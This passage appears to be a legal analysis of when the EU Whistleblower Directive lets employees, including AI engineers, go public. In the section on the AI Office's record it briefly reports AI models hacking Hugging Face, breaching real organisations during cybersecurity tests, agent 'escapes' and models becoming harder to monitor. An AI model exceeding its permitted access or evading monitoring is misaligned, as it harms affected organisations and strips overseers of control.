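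Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes per case collecting information from interviews, news reports and academic work.

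They also found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including 20–30% who were unjustly dismissed. The figures are ranges because the sources were sometimes unclear about what had happened. In at least 40% of cases, doubt that anyone would act on a report deterred people from reporting. These findings help explain why people might avoid their employer's channel, but Beri and Baker do not compare retaliation between people who first reported internally and people who first reported externally, so their results cannot show which first step is safer.

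The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, and 73% of the cases took place in the United States. The even split between first steps is also imprecise because there are only 30 cases. Even among notable whistleblowers, the true share who start internally could plausibly be from a third to two thirds.

The focus on famous cases probably exaggerates how often people end up reporting outside the company, because a problem that a company quietly fixes rarely makes anyone famous. This is consistent with the studies cited in Recital 33 of the Directive, in which most whistleblowers reported internally. The shift from internal to external reporting is more credible than the exact percentages, since Beri and Baker cite a 2019 study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips that found the same pattern without relying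 on famous cases.

This study is also hard to apply to the Directive because its "external" category includes journalists and publishers as well as authorities. Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks counts as external, and so would a confidential report to a regulator, but the Directive would treat only the leak as public disclosure.

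## When does an authority's failure permit going public?

Two of the conditions for public disclosure depend on the authority. Under Article 15(1)(a) of the Directive, an engineer may go public if she reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. Under Article 15(1)(b)(ii), she may skip the authority if she reasonably believes that reporting to it would risk retaliation or be unlikely to get the breach effectively addressed. This exception avoids a wait of months, but its limits are much less clear.

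### Reporting first and waiting

Article 15(1)(a) applies to someone who "first reported internally and externally, or directly externally". Both routes include an external report, so an internal report alone never satisfies the condition. An engineer whose compliance department ignores her report for a year still has to report to an authority and wait again before going public, unless an exception applies.

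The wording is easy to misread because it measures the wait by the company's deadline in Article 9 "or" the authority's deadline in Article 11. Suppose the engineer reports to her company on 1 September and to an authority on 1 December. The company's deadline passes on 8 December, and she could argue that she may then publish, even though the authority has had her report for only a week. This reading is hard to reconcile with recital 79, which links appropriate follow-up to the duties of the competent authorities, so she should wait until the authority's deadline passes.

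The external report must also comply with the Directive's reporting rules, and some national laws add further conditions. Whistleblowing International Network's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* notes that the Commission's 2024 assessment found national restrictions on reporting directly to authorities. Where such a restriction is still in force, an employer could use it to challenge both the external report and the later publication.

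### How long the wait lasts

A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If it sends no acknowledgement, the three months start when the seven days end, so ignoring a report delays the feedback deadline by a week at most.

An authority has the same seven days to acknowledge a report, but it need not do so if the reporting person asked it not to, or if it reasonably believes that acknowledging the report would endanger the confidentiality of her identity. It then has three months to give feedback, or six in duly justified cases, which recital 67 links to the nature and complexity of the subject. Many reports about advanced AI models would qualify, since an authority may need to repeat a technical evaluation before it knows whether the company broke a rule. The Directive does not expressly require the authority to announce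 an extension, so the engineer may not know after three months whether she has to wait another three.

Article 11 also gives no starting point for the authority's feedback period. Counting from the acknowledgement would match the rule for companies, but counting from receipt of the report seems more natural because an authority may lawfully send no acknowledgement. The two dates are normally no more than a week apart, so the cautious choice is to wait the extra week before going public.

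The table gives the dates for an engineer who makes her first report on 1 September 2026. In each range, the first date is counted from receipt and the last from an acknowledgement on the seventh day. National rules on weekends and holidays may move the dates slightly.

| What she does | Authority receives the report | End of three months | End of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports directly to an authority | 1 September 2026 | 1–8 December 2026 | 1–8 March 2027 |
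| Reports to the company and an authority on the same day | 1 September 2026 | 1–8 December 2026 | 1–8 March 2027 |
| Reports to the company, waits until its deadline on 8 December, then reports to an authority | 9 December 2026 | 9–16 March 2027 | 9–16 June 2027 |
| Reports only to the company | Never | Never | Never |

Reporting to the company and the authority at the same time therefore adds no delay, but the process can take more than nine months if she first gives the company its full three months and only then reports to the authority.

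AI companies can release models much faster than this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. It began the rollout 27 days later, on 3 September. An employee may therefore have little time between learning of a problem and the release, although these dates do not suggest a breach.

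If an employee had reported a breach connected with the model to the AI Office on 7 August, the Office's own deadlines, as Pingen describes them, would have required it to confirm receipt by 18 August and say by 27 August whether it was competent. Its feedback would have been due around 7 November, more than nine weeks after the rollout began. To satisfy Article 15(1)(a) before 3 September, the employee would have needed to report by the start of June, before the Directive covered breaches of the AI Act.

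This condition is therefore more useful for breaches that continue after a release, such as weak cybersecurity or a serious incident that the company still hasn't reported.

### Is an unfinished investigation "appropriate action"?

After three months, the authority may tell the engineer only that it is still investigating. Recital 58 allows such a reply while the recipient is still deciding what follow-up is appropriate, although the passage concerns internal reporting. But the test in Article 15(1)(a) is whether the authority has acted, and an authority can meet its duty to give feedback by sending a letter before anyone has examined the evidence.

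Her employer would argue that a real investigation is appropriate action even if unfinished. Article 5 defines follow-up to include investigations. Article 11 requires the authority to communicate the final outcome separately and sets no deadline for doing so, which suggests that an investigation may last longer than the feedback period.

The engineer could rely on recital 79, under which the follow-up is assessed by objective criteria, including the authority's obligation "to put an end to any possible breach". If the company is still selling a model without the required safeguards, she could argue that an investigation is inadequate unless the authority also takes temporary measures. Under the recital, whether the follow-up is adequate depends on the circumstances and on the rules that the company broke.

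The employer's argument is stronger if the authority has asked for documents, interviewed people or tested the model, because otherwise many complex cases could become public after three months even though the authority was doing its job. The engineer's argument is stronger if the authority has only sent form letters, or if it has confirmed the breach but let it continue.

She cannot rely on this condition just because she dislikes the result. An authority that checked the evidence properly and found no breach has probably taken appropriate action, and under recital 79, closing a clearly minor case can be enough. She would have a stronger argument if the authority closed the file without requesting the evaluation logs she had told it about.

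The authority may also have acted without telling her. Article 15(1)(b) requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that one of its exceptions applies, but Article 15(1)(a) lacks that wording. Suppose she hears nothing, publishes in March, and then learns that the authority had been examining the company's files since October. Her employer could argue that the condition was never met, even if she had reasonably assumed that the authority had done nothing. German law avoids this problem because section 32 of its whistleblower statute also protects someone who received no feedback in time about appropriate follow-up. Elsewhere, before publishing, she should ask the authority in writing what it has done.

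### Does a report to the AI Office start the period?

Under Article 5, only a report to a national authority counts as external reporting. On a literal reading, an engineer who reported only to the AI Office, waited six months and then went to a newspaper would therefore not have met the first requirement of Article 15(1)(a).

Article 6(4) offers a way around this, because it protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report externally. An employer could argue that this protects only the report to the Office, not a later publication. But the provision refers to protection "as laid down in this Directive", which includes protection for public disclosures, and recital 69 aims at common minimum standards for people who report to EU bodies.

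The broader reading also makes more sense for AI. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If only a national report counted, the engineer would have to report to an authority that could not act, just to keep the option of going public. A court would probably want to avoid that result, although the definitions give the employer a serious argument.

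Even on the broader reading, the deadline is uncertain because the time limits in Article 11 bind only national authorities. A court could apply them to the Office by analogy, but the Directive does not expressly provide for this.

The engineer can reduce the risk by reporting to the AI Office and a national whistleblowing authority on the same day. The national authority is clearly a competent authority, so her report to it starts the period. But it might only refer the case to the Office. Recital 66 lists referral as a possible kind of follow-up, so her employer could still argue that the national authority acted appropriately. Reporting to both also means more people handle information that could identify her.

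### Going public because of a risk of retaliation

Under Article 15(1)(b)(ii), the engineer can skip the authority and go public if she reasonably believes she risks retaliation "in the case of external reporting". A manager who punishes internal complaints gives her a reason to avoid the company's channel, but to avoid the authority as well, she needs to explain how her employer would discover a report that the authority must keep confidential.

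She might have a good explanation if very few people knew the test result, because she could then be identified even if she used the AI Office's anonymous inbox. Her case would be much weaker if hundreds of employees had access to the same files.

A formal investigation can also expose people, because the company under investigation may gain access to the evidence against it. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft's safeguards for access to the file but recommended stronger protection for third parties who give information to the Commission. The draft concerns proceedings about AI systems, so it is relevant to an engineer concerned about a chatbot or another product, but it does not show how well the AI Office would protect someone who reports on a general-purpose model.

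Article 15 does not specify how large the risk of retaliation must be. On a literal reading, any reasonable fear of retaliation is enough. But most whistleblowers have some reason to fear retaliation, so this reading would let many of them skip the authority. It is also unclear whether the article's phrase "the particular circumstances of the case" limits the retaliation ground or only the ground about a low prospect of action. A court would probably look for something specific, such as an earlier leak from the same authority or the dismissal of a colleague who had reported confidentially.

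The Directive does not require public disclosure to be the safer option. This would answer her employer if the company also argued that publishing under her own name exposes her to more retaliation than a confidential report. She might also publish anonymously, or believe that public attention would deter the company from dismissing her.

### When is there a low prospect of action?

The Directive gives three examples of particular circumstances: someone may conceal or destroy evidence, an authority may be colluding with the perpetrator, or an authority may be involved in the breach. The last could apply if an authority itself uses the unlawful AI system that a whistleblower would report to it.

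Recital 62 also treats the destruction of evidence as a reason to go to an authority, so an engineer who skips the authority should be able to explain why it could not secure the evidence in time. For example, she might know that managers plan to delete the evaluation logs as soon as a regulator contacts them. A newspaper article could prompt them to delete the logs too, so this reason is most convincing if she can publish the evidence itself.

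It is less clear whether an authority's general weakness counts. A narrow reading would exclude it, because the examples all describe something wrong in the individual case. Scarce staff affects every report an authority receives, so on this reading it is not a particular circumstance. If it were enough, people in countries with weak regulators could always go straight to the press.

On a broader reading, the words "such as" leave the list open, and the test is whether anyone will effectively address the particular breach. An honest authority with no power to act may be as ineffective as a corrupt one. European human rights law gives this reading some support. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights protected a press officer in the prosecution service who had given letters to a newspaper. It did so partly because neither the law nor internal rules gave him anyone to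 report to except his superiors. According to Recital 31, the Directive draws on the Court's case law.

Scarce staff alone would probably not satisfy either reading. AIWI counts three staff members who receive reports through the AI Office's channel, but this figure does not show how many people investigate them. Statistics could help an engineer if they showed that an authority rarely acted on reports like hers. Under Article 27, Member States send the Commission annual figures on reports, investigations and outcomes, but only if these are available centrally. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* calls for such data to be systematically collected and published. Without the data, the engineer will struggle to prove that an authority is generally ineffective.

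Staffing matters more if it directly affects her case. If the release is two weeks away and an authority tells her that nobody can look at her report for four months, she has specific evidence that the authority will not address the breach in time.

A missing authority is a better reason for going public. If a Member State has not designated anyone to enforce the rule in question, a general whistleblowing office has nobody to pass the report to. An existing office may also be at risk of abolition. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* records that Slovakia's government reversed its moves to abolish the country's whistleblowing authority after EU enforcement and a court suspension. During that dispute, a whistleblower could reasonably have doubted that the office would survive to finish an investigation. But that doubt would not have been enough to justify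 going public if a specialist regulator could still have acted. For general-purpose models, a gap in national enforcement matters less because the AI Office is responsible for enforcement.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Office's early record is evidence of how it would handle a report about a general-purpose model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers the Commission gained on 2 August, which include evaluating models and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

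Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November that all the companies had replied and the Office was analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

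By then, the Office also had specific incidents to deal with. OpenAI had revealed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Help Net Security reports.

Sources disagree about when the Office first asked the two companies about these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, says the Office sent requests because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Virkkunen's remarks in that account describe questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring, which match the August requests. DN dates the specific questions about the incidents to 6 November. That date is more reliable because it comes from Virkkunen's own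 briefing, although the Office may have contacted the companies earlier, in October.

In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

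In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

An engineer who wanted to skip the Office could point out that it had publicly confirmed nothing stronger than requests for information four months after gaining its powers. Civil society groups were also pressing for stronger action. Uuk describes an open letter that urged the EU to follow the requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their models.

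Her employer could answer that the Office sent its first requests within about three weeks and then asked more detailed questions. Virkkunen told ECO that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that investigations may follow. The Office's reliance on the press also suggests that it would value an insider's report, which could identify incidents the companies had missed or left out.

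If the breach is an ordinary one, the employer has the better argument. The record shows that the Office is slow compared with the pace of AI releases, but not that it ignores serious problems. However, the record covers highly publicised incidents, so it is weak evidence of how the Office treats a confidential report that nobody else knows about.

The same record shows why the unclear start of the authority's period could matter. Suppose an Anthropic employee in the EU had reported the incidents on 2 August. If the three months ran from receipt, they would have ended on 2 November, four days before the Office sent its specific questions. If they ran from an acknowledgement on 9 August, they would have ended on 9 November, three days after it sent them. The company could also argue that the broader requests in August were already appropriate action.

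### What if the Office thinks it has no power?

The dispute about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models also affects what the Office will do with a report. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also be grounds for action if they amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

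Suppose an engineer discovers dangerously weak safeguards around a model that is still in testing and has not escaped. The official's statement gives her good grounds to believe that the Office will not act, but it also suggests that there is no breach to report. She would have to argue that the Act probably applies to this model even though the Commission has chosen not to enforce it. She could argue this because the official's statement does not bind a court, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

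She would be in a stronger position if she reported to the Office first and waited for it to say whether it is competent. If the Office refers her to another authority, she should report there. If it replies that the AI Act does not cover the conduct, she will find it harder to claim later that she reasonably believed there was a breach. But if it accepts that the company may have broken a rule and explains that no authority can act, she has written evidence of a low prospect of effective action. She could then rely on Article 15(1)(b)(ii) without waiting three months.

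## What does "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest" mean?

The danger test is the only condition for public disclosure that does not depend on an authority. Someone relying on it need not report to anyone first or explain why an authority would fail. Under Article 15(1)(b)(i) of the Directive's consolidated text, the person needs reasonable grounds to believe that "the breach may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The article's two examples are an emergency situation and a risk of irreversible damage.

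The Directive does not define these terms, and the EU's Court of Justice does not seem to have interpreted them, so their meaning has to come from the Directive's wording, recitals and drafting history.

The test is the same in every field the Directive covers, and it is easiest to follow where the danger is measurable. Suppose a technician at a chemical plant discovers that his employer skipped a compulsory inspection of a tank of toxic gas, in breach of an EU rule within the Directive's scope.

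### The danger must come from the breach

The danger must come from the breach itself, not just from the company's work. If the plant inspected the tank properly but filed the report a week late, the late filing endangers nobody, however poisonous the gas is. Skipping the inspection could endanger people, because a weak tank wall might go unnoticed until it fails.

Breaches of paperwork duties are harder to classify. Recital 70 gives documentation and notification duties as examples of "ancillary provisions", and allows Member States to reduce the work that reports about them cause. Some documents exist to prevent harm, however, so an employer would go too far in arguing that breaching such a duty is never a danger in itself. If the company never told the fire brigade which gas the tank holds, firefighters could arrive without the right masks. The purpose of the rule therefore matters more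 than whether it concerns paperwork. This will also be relevant to missing AI evaluations.

The article uses the words "may constitute", so on a literal reading it protects the technician if he reasonably believes that the tank could be dangerous. He does not have to show that it will leak, or even that it is definitely unsafe. A court would probably require more than a bare possibility, since almost any breach of a safety rule could be dangerous in some circumstances.

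### "Imminent" or "manifest"

The word "or" makes these alternatives, so a danger needs to be only one of them.

"Imminent" most naturally refers to time, but the article does not specify a number of days. A court could ask only whether the harm is close, or it could compare the time left with the time an authority would need to act. On the second approach, a tank that will probably fail in two months is an imminent danger if the authority needs four months, but not if inspectors can come tomorrow. The comparison is sensible, but the danger test does not mention authorities, and Article 15(1)(b)(ii) already covers cases where an authority is unlikely to be effective.

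A distant danger may sometimes count as imminent if it is certain to occur. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a long-term peril might be imminent, "however far off it might be", if it was certain and inevitable. The case is only an analogy, because it concerned when necessity excuses a state for breaching its international obligations. The court also required much more certainty than the Directive's word "may" does.

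"Manifest" is best read as evident to someone who knows the same facts as the whistleblower. It cannot mean evident to everybody, because such a danger would hardly need a whistleblower, and recital 43 excludes information that is already fully public. If measurements show that the tank wall has thinned to half the legal minimum, the danger is manifest to anyone who sees them, even though the plant's neighbours know nothing about it.

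The test is harder to apply when experts dispute the danger. The employer could argue that a danger is not manifest if competent people disagree about it. The technician could answer that it is enough that the breach "may" constitute a manifest danger. But the more the experts disagree, the harder it is to call the danger evident, and he would then do better to show that it is imminent.

In English, "manifest" could also describe a danger that has already begun to appear. On that reading, the test would cover harm that is about to happen or already happening, but not a well-documented danger that is still years away. The other language versions help clarify the word, because all versions are equally authentic and the Court of Justice compares them when a meaning is unclear.

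The French version has "danger imminent ou manifeste" and the German has "unmittelbare oder offenkundige Gefährdung". "Manifeste" and "offenkundig" ordinarily mean "obvious", and neither suggests that the harm has started. Both versions also have equivalents of "or" and "may".

In the German version, "unmittelbar" can mean immediate or direct. If it meant direct, a leaking tank would qualify, but a company that sold ingredients for explosives to unvetted customers might not, since somebody else would have to misuse them. That reading would fit poorly with recital 8, under which whistleblower protection is expected to help prevent the illicit manufacture of homemade explosives. The English and French versions also use a word that refers to time. The Court would therefore probably read "unmittelbar" as immediate, so a danger could qualify even if it depends on someone else's misuse.

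### Whose interest, and how serious a danger

The Directive does not define "public interest" either. According to Recital 3, breaches may seriously harm it by creating "significant risks for the welfare of society". This excludes purely private harm, such as a manager's refusal to pay the technician for his overtime. Under Recital 22, Member States may use other procedures for personal conflicts that affect only the reporting person.

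A danger to the public interest does not have to involve many victims. Recital 80 refers to harm to "a person's physical integrity", in the singular. A faulty medical device might kill only one patient, but the danger is still public because safety rules protect whoever receives the device.

The public interest also goes beyond health and safety, since the Directive covers financial services, competition and the EU's own finances, among other fields. False accounts at a bank could therefore meet the test if they were about to cost thousands of people their savings, though an employer would point out that financial losses, unlike deaths, can sometimes be reversed.

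The article does not say that the danger must be serious. A recital in the Council of the European Union's position of January 2019 used stricter language, giving "an imminent risk of a substantial and specific danger" to life, health, safety or the environment as a reason to go to an authority instead of the employer. The danger test contains neither "substantial" nor "specific". A court would probably still require a serious danger, because recital 3 refers to serious harm and both of the article's examples describe grave situations.

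### Reasonable grounds for the belief

The test in Recital 32 is based on what the person knew at the time, but it covers only whether the reported facts are true. Article 15 uses the same phrase, "reasonable grounds to believe", about the danger, so the same test should apply there. The technician would therefore keep his protection even if the device he used to measure the wall turned out to be faulty.

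Under the Council's January position, people who stopped reasonably believing their report because of new information might lose protection against any later retaliation, unless they reported that information in due time. The final Directive has no such rule.

The technician must have reasonable grounds for his fear, however sincere it is. He should be able to point to something specific, such as measurements, an engineer's warning or a similar accident at another plant. Under recital 93, the presumption of retaliation helps him only after he shows, on the face of it, that he made the disclosure in accordance with the Directive. He should therefore expect to need evidence of the danger early in a court case, before his employer has to justify dismissing him.

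### Recital 80 and irreversible damage

Article 15 presents a risk of irreversible damage as an example of an imminent or manifest danger, but Recital 80, in the Official Journal text, lists it separately. The recital would protect people who reasonably believe that there is such a danger, "or a risk of irreversible damage, including harm to a person's physical integrity".

The difference matters for harm that is permanent but neither close nor evident. If irreversible damage is only an example, an employer can argue that the danger must still be imminent or manifest. If it is a separate alternative, the technician needs only a risk of permanent harm, such as a death at some unknown future date.

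The recital cannot replace Article 15. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU act has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. But the article's phrase "such as where there is" is ambiguous. It could mean that a risk of irreversible damage always counts as an imminent or manifest danger, and a court may use the recital to choose this meaning without contradicting the article.

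Applied without limits, this meaning would make the test very easy to satisfy, because death is irreversible and many breaches of safety rules carry some tiny risk of it. A court that followed the recital would therefore need to add a limit, such as a minimum probability. A whistleblower would be safer treating irreversibility as a strong reason for finding a danger to the public interest, and still explaining why that danger is close or evident.

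### How the wording changed

The phrase "imminent or manifest danger" was already in the Commission's 2018 proposal, but the words around it changed during the negotiations.

| Text | Role of irreversible damage | Must the person also show that reporting would not work? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2018 | Separate alternative | Yes. The danger or risk had to be the reason why nobody could reasonably expect the person to use the reporting channels |
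| Council position, January 2019 | Separate alternative | Yes. There had to be a low prospect that reporting would get the breach effectively addressed |
| Compromise text, March 2019 | Example in the article, separate alternative in the recital | No |
| Final Directive, October 2019 | Example in the article, separate alternative in the recital | No |

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission*, a short note on the 2018 proposal, gives the proposal's wording. In that version, the danger mattered because it explained why the person had bypassed the normal channels. The Council's January text made this more explicit by also requiring a person who went public because of a danger to have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach had a low prospect of being effectively addressed through those channels.

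The March compromise, set out in the Council of the European Union's note of 14 March, removed this requirement from the danger test and made the low prospect of action a separate ground for going public. The note summarises the main points of the deal without explaining this change, but the effect is clear. An employer who argues that the technician loses his protection because an authority could have dealt with the tank is asking the court to restore a condition that the negotiators removed.

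The history is less helpful on recital 80. The recital's "or" matches the January version of the article, so the negotiators may have failed to update it when the article changed. But they edited the recital in March, deleting the words "which would not be addressed through internal and/or external reporting" and keeping the "or". This makes an oversight less likely but does not prove that they wanted irreversible damage to be a separate ground.

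Later edits did not resolve the mismatch. The European Parliament approved the text in its resolution of 16 April, *Protection of persons reporting on breaches of Union law* (2019), before the EU's lawyer-linguists had finished checking it. The published article differs from the March version only in style, for example by using "danger to" instead of "danger for" the public interest. The published recital refers to "a person's physical integrity", where the March text had only "physical integrity".

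### A narrow reading and a broad one

On a narrow reading, the danger test allows public disclosure only as a last resort in an emergency. It would protect the technician only if the tank could leak before an authority had time to prevent it.

The European Court of Human Rights gives this reading some support. In *Guja*, it held that employees should first go to a superior or a competent authority, and to the public only "as a last resort" when that is clearly impracticable. Recital 33 refers to the court's criteria for balancing the employer's interests against the public's. There is also a practical argument for this reading, because a false alarm in a newspaper is much harder to undo than a mistaken report to an inspector. If the tank will not fail for two years, an authority can check the measurements and order repairs without alarming a town over what may be a mistake.

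On a broad reading, a grave and evident danger is enough even if it is distant. The best argument for this reading is the word "or", because "manifest" would add nothing to the test if every danger had to be imminent. The obligation in Article 10 to use the reporting channels also applies "without prejudice to" Article 15(1)(b), so the Directive allows some people to bypass them. The removal of the "low prospect" requirement in March 2019 supports the broad reading too.

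Human rights law supports the narrow reading less than *Guja* suggests. In *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the order of the channels is not absolute. The Council of Europe's 2014 recommendation on whistleblowers, one of the Directive's models according to recital 31, sets no fixed order, so the choice of channel depends on the circumstances of each case. Human rights law sets only a minimum, so the Directive can protect more disclosures than the Convention requires.

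The text and its history favour the broad reading, at least on whether a distant danger can ever qualify. The main problem with that reading is that it lets people bypass an authority that could have solved the problem quietly. A court could address this by requiring better evidence and more serious harm when the danger is further away. Even so, a judge is likely to ask why the technician did not call the inspectors first, whatever the article's wording, because he has little to lose by doing so if he has two years.

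### How probability, severity and time interact

The numbers in this example are invented. The tank stands near a town, and the technician expects an authority to take four months to investigate and order repairs. The table applies the two readings to four possible faults.

| Fault | Chance of a leak within four months | Harm if the tank leaks | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
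| A valve with a 2% chance of failing each month | About 8% | 50 deaths | Probably met | Probably met |
| Corrosion with a 90% chance of breaking the wall, but not for two years | Close to zero | 50 deaths | Not met | Probably met |
| A loose seal with a 20% chance of leaking each month | About 59% | Five people with sore eyes for a day | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| A tiny flaw with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak each month | About 4 in a million | 50 deaths | Not met | Not met |

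The valve has a 98% chance of surviving each month, so it has about a 92% chance of surviving all four months and an 8% chance of leaking before the authority acts. A leak would kill 50 people, so the expected number of deaths in that time is about four. Few people would accept an 8% chance of a disaster this size.

The corrosion has a 90% chance of killing 50 people, or 45 expected deaths, more than ten times as many as for the valve in four months. Yet it is the harder case legally, because there is plenty of time to repair the wall. A court therefore cannot apply the test just by multiplying probability by severity. It also has to decide how much weight to give the time available, and the two readings differ on this.

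The loose seal is the most likely to leak, but the harm would be minor and temporary. The tiny flaw could kill as many people as the valve, but the chance is negligible. If a court treated any risk of irreversible damage as sufficient, as a literal reading of recital 80 suggests, even the tiny flaw would count as an imminent or manifest danger.

The authority's speed can also change the result. If inspectors could shut off the valve within three days, the chance of a leak before then would be only about 0.2%, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.1. On the narrow reading, the technician should call the inspectors. On the broad reading, he could still go to a newspaper if the danger was evident.

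No court would need figures this exact, and a whistleblower will rarely have them. But the general approach is familiar in law. German police law, for example, lets the police act on a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater.

### What the AI Act's thresholds can add

When a disclosure concerns AI, a court could look to the AI Act's own risk thresholds. The closest is in Article 90, which allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Like the danger test, this threshold depends on a suspicion about harm that may not have happened yet.

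The words "concrete identifiable" could help a court interpret "manifest". They suggest a danger that someone can describe specifically, including how the harm would happen, rather than general unease about a technology. The panel must also give the facts and reasons behind its alert, and that is a sensible standard for a whistleblower's notes too.

The two thresholds still differ. The panel can send an alert without suspecting a breach, and the risk need not be imminent. But the risk must exist at Union level, whereas a danger to a single town could meet the danger test. An alert prompts the Commission to look into the matter, while a newspaper article reaches the public at once, so a court might expect more of a whistleblower than of the panel. However, an employee may know only part of the story, and it would be unfair to expect her to analyse the risk as a panel would.

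Article 93 sets a higher threshold. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. This would be the wrong standard for a whistleblower, who may be speaking out because nobody has evaluated the model.

The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) is more useful for judging severity. A single death is enough to meet it. It includes harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", which supports counting dangers that depend on another person's actions. But it describes harm that has already happened, while the danger test concerns harm that could still happen. The definition also includes infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool's unlawful discrimination against one applicant could be a serious incident without being an imminent or manifest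 danger to the public interest.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This supports weighing the two together, as in the tank example, but the definition does not include how soon the harm would occur, which the word "imminent" makes part of the danger test.

These thresholds cannot replace the danger test, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to infringements of the Act without changing the Directive's conditions. An employer therefore cannot defeat an engineer's claim merely by showing that the scientific panel would not have sent an alert. The engineer also cannot rely on a concrete, identifiable risk alone, because the danger must come from a breach and be imminent or manifest.

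## How have national laws and courts applied the danger test?

A court will apply the French version of the danger test if the technician who found the uninspected gas tank works in Lyon, and the Italian version if he works in Milan. Both versions differ from the Directive in ways that could decide a case.

### How four countries word the test

Germany sets out the test in section 32 of its whistleblower statute, the Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz. *LOI no 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (Assemblée nationale et Sénat, 2022) sets out the French version, in a rewritten Article 8 of Sapin II, an earlier anti-corruption law. Ireland's version is in section 10 of the amended *Protected Disclosures Act 2014*, as consolidated by the Law Reform Commission (2014), and Italy's is in Article 15 of Legislative Decree 24/2023 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2023).

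| Country | "Imminent *or* manifest"? | Emergencies and irreversible damage | Main additions or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Required causes of the danger, although "comparable circumstances" also count | A separate ban on publishing incorrect information |
| France, information from work | Yes | Examples | No mention of reasonable belief; good faith and no direct payment; an exception for national defence and security |
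| France, other information | No, the danger must be "grave and imminent" | Not mentioned | As above, and the person needs first-hand knowledge |
| Ireland | Yes | Examples | Reasonable belief that the information and any allegations are "substantially true" |
| Italy | Yes | Not mentioned | Loss of protection after certain defamation rulings |

For information that people learn through work, all four countries keep the Directive's "or", so an employer cannot insist that a danger be both imminent and manifest. Italy's decree has "o" ("or"), which prevails over the paraphrase in ANAC's *Relazione illustrativa* that an Italian employer might cite. That explanatory report, on the website of Italy's anti-corruption authority, gives the Directive's test as "imminente e palese" (imminent *and* manifest).

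France applies its stricter test to people outside the Directive, such as a hobbyist who discovers a danger while testing a chatbot at home. Because she did not learn of the danger through work, French law can protect her only if it is both grave and imminent.

### Examples or requirements

The Directive lists an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage as examples of a qualifying danger. The German statute requires the danger to exist *because of* an emergency, a risk of irreversible damage or comparable circumstances. This makes little difference to the technician, since the deaths he fears would be irreversible.

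The German wording could matter when a danger is serious and evident but reversible. Suppose an accountant finds that a bank has hidden losses that threaten thousands of savers. Because a compensation scheme might repay them, in Germany she may have to show that the situation is comparable to an emergency. A German court could probably accept that argument, because "comparable circumstances" is a flexible phrase and EU law requires national courts to interpret their statutes in line with a directive as far as the wording allows.

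Italy's decree left out both examples. ANAC restored them in its 2023 guidelines, but described them as situations where the breach must come to light promptly and receive wide publicity to prevent its effects. Neither the decree nor the Directive requires that publicity would help, though it is a sensible question to consider. If an Italian court did require it, the technician would have to explain what a newspaper article could achieve that a call to the inspectors could not.

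Italian law also uses the danger test to decide who may report to an authority. Under Article 6 of the decree, external reporting is open only to someone who meets one of four conditions:

- the company has no proper internal channel;
- an earlier internal report received no follow-up;
- the person has good reason to expect that an internal report would be ineffective or lead to retaliation;
- the danger test is met.

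This is hard to reconcile with Article 10 of the Directive, which lets people go to an authority without giving a reason. It also has the strange result that if danger is the technician's only ground for contacting an authority, the same danger entitles him to call a newspaper instead. An Italian judge who dislikes that result might interpret the test strictly, which would make it harder to go to either the authority or the newspaper.

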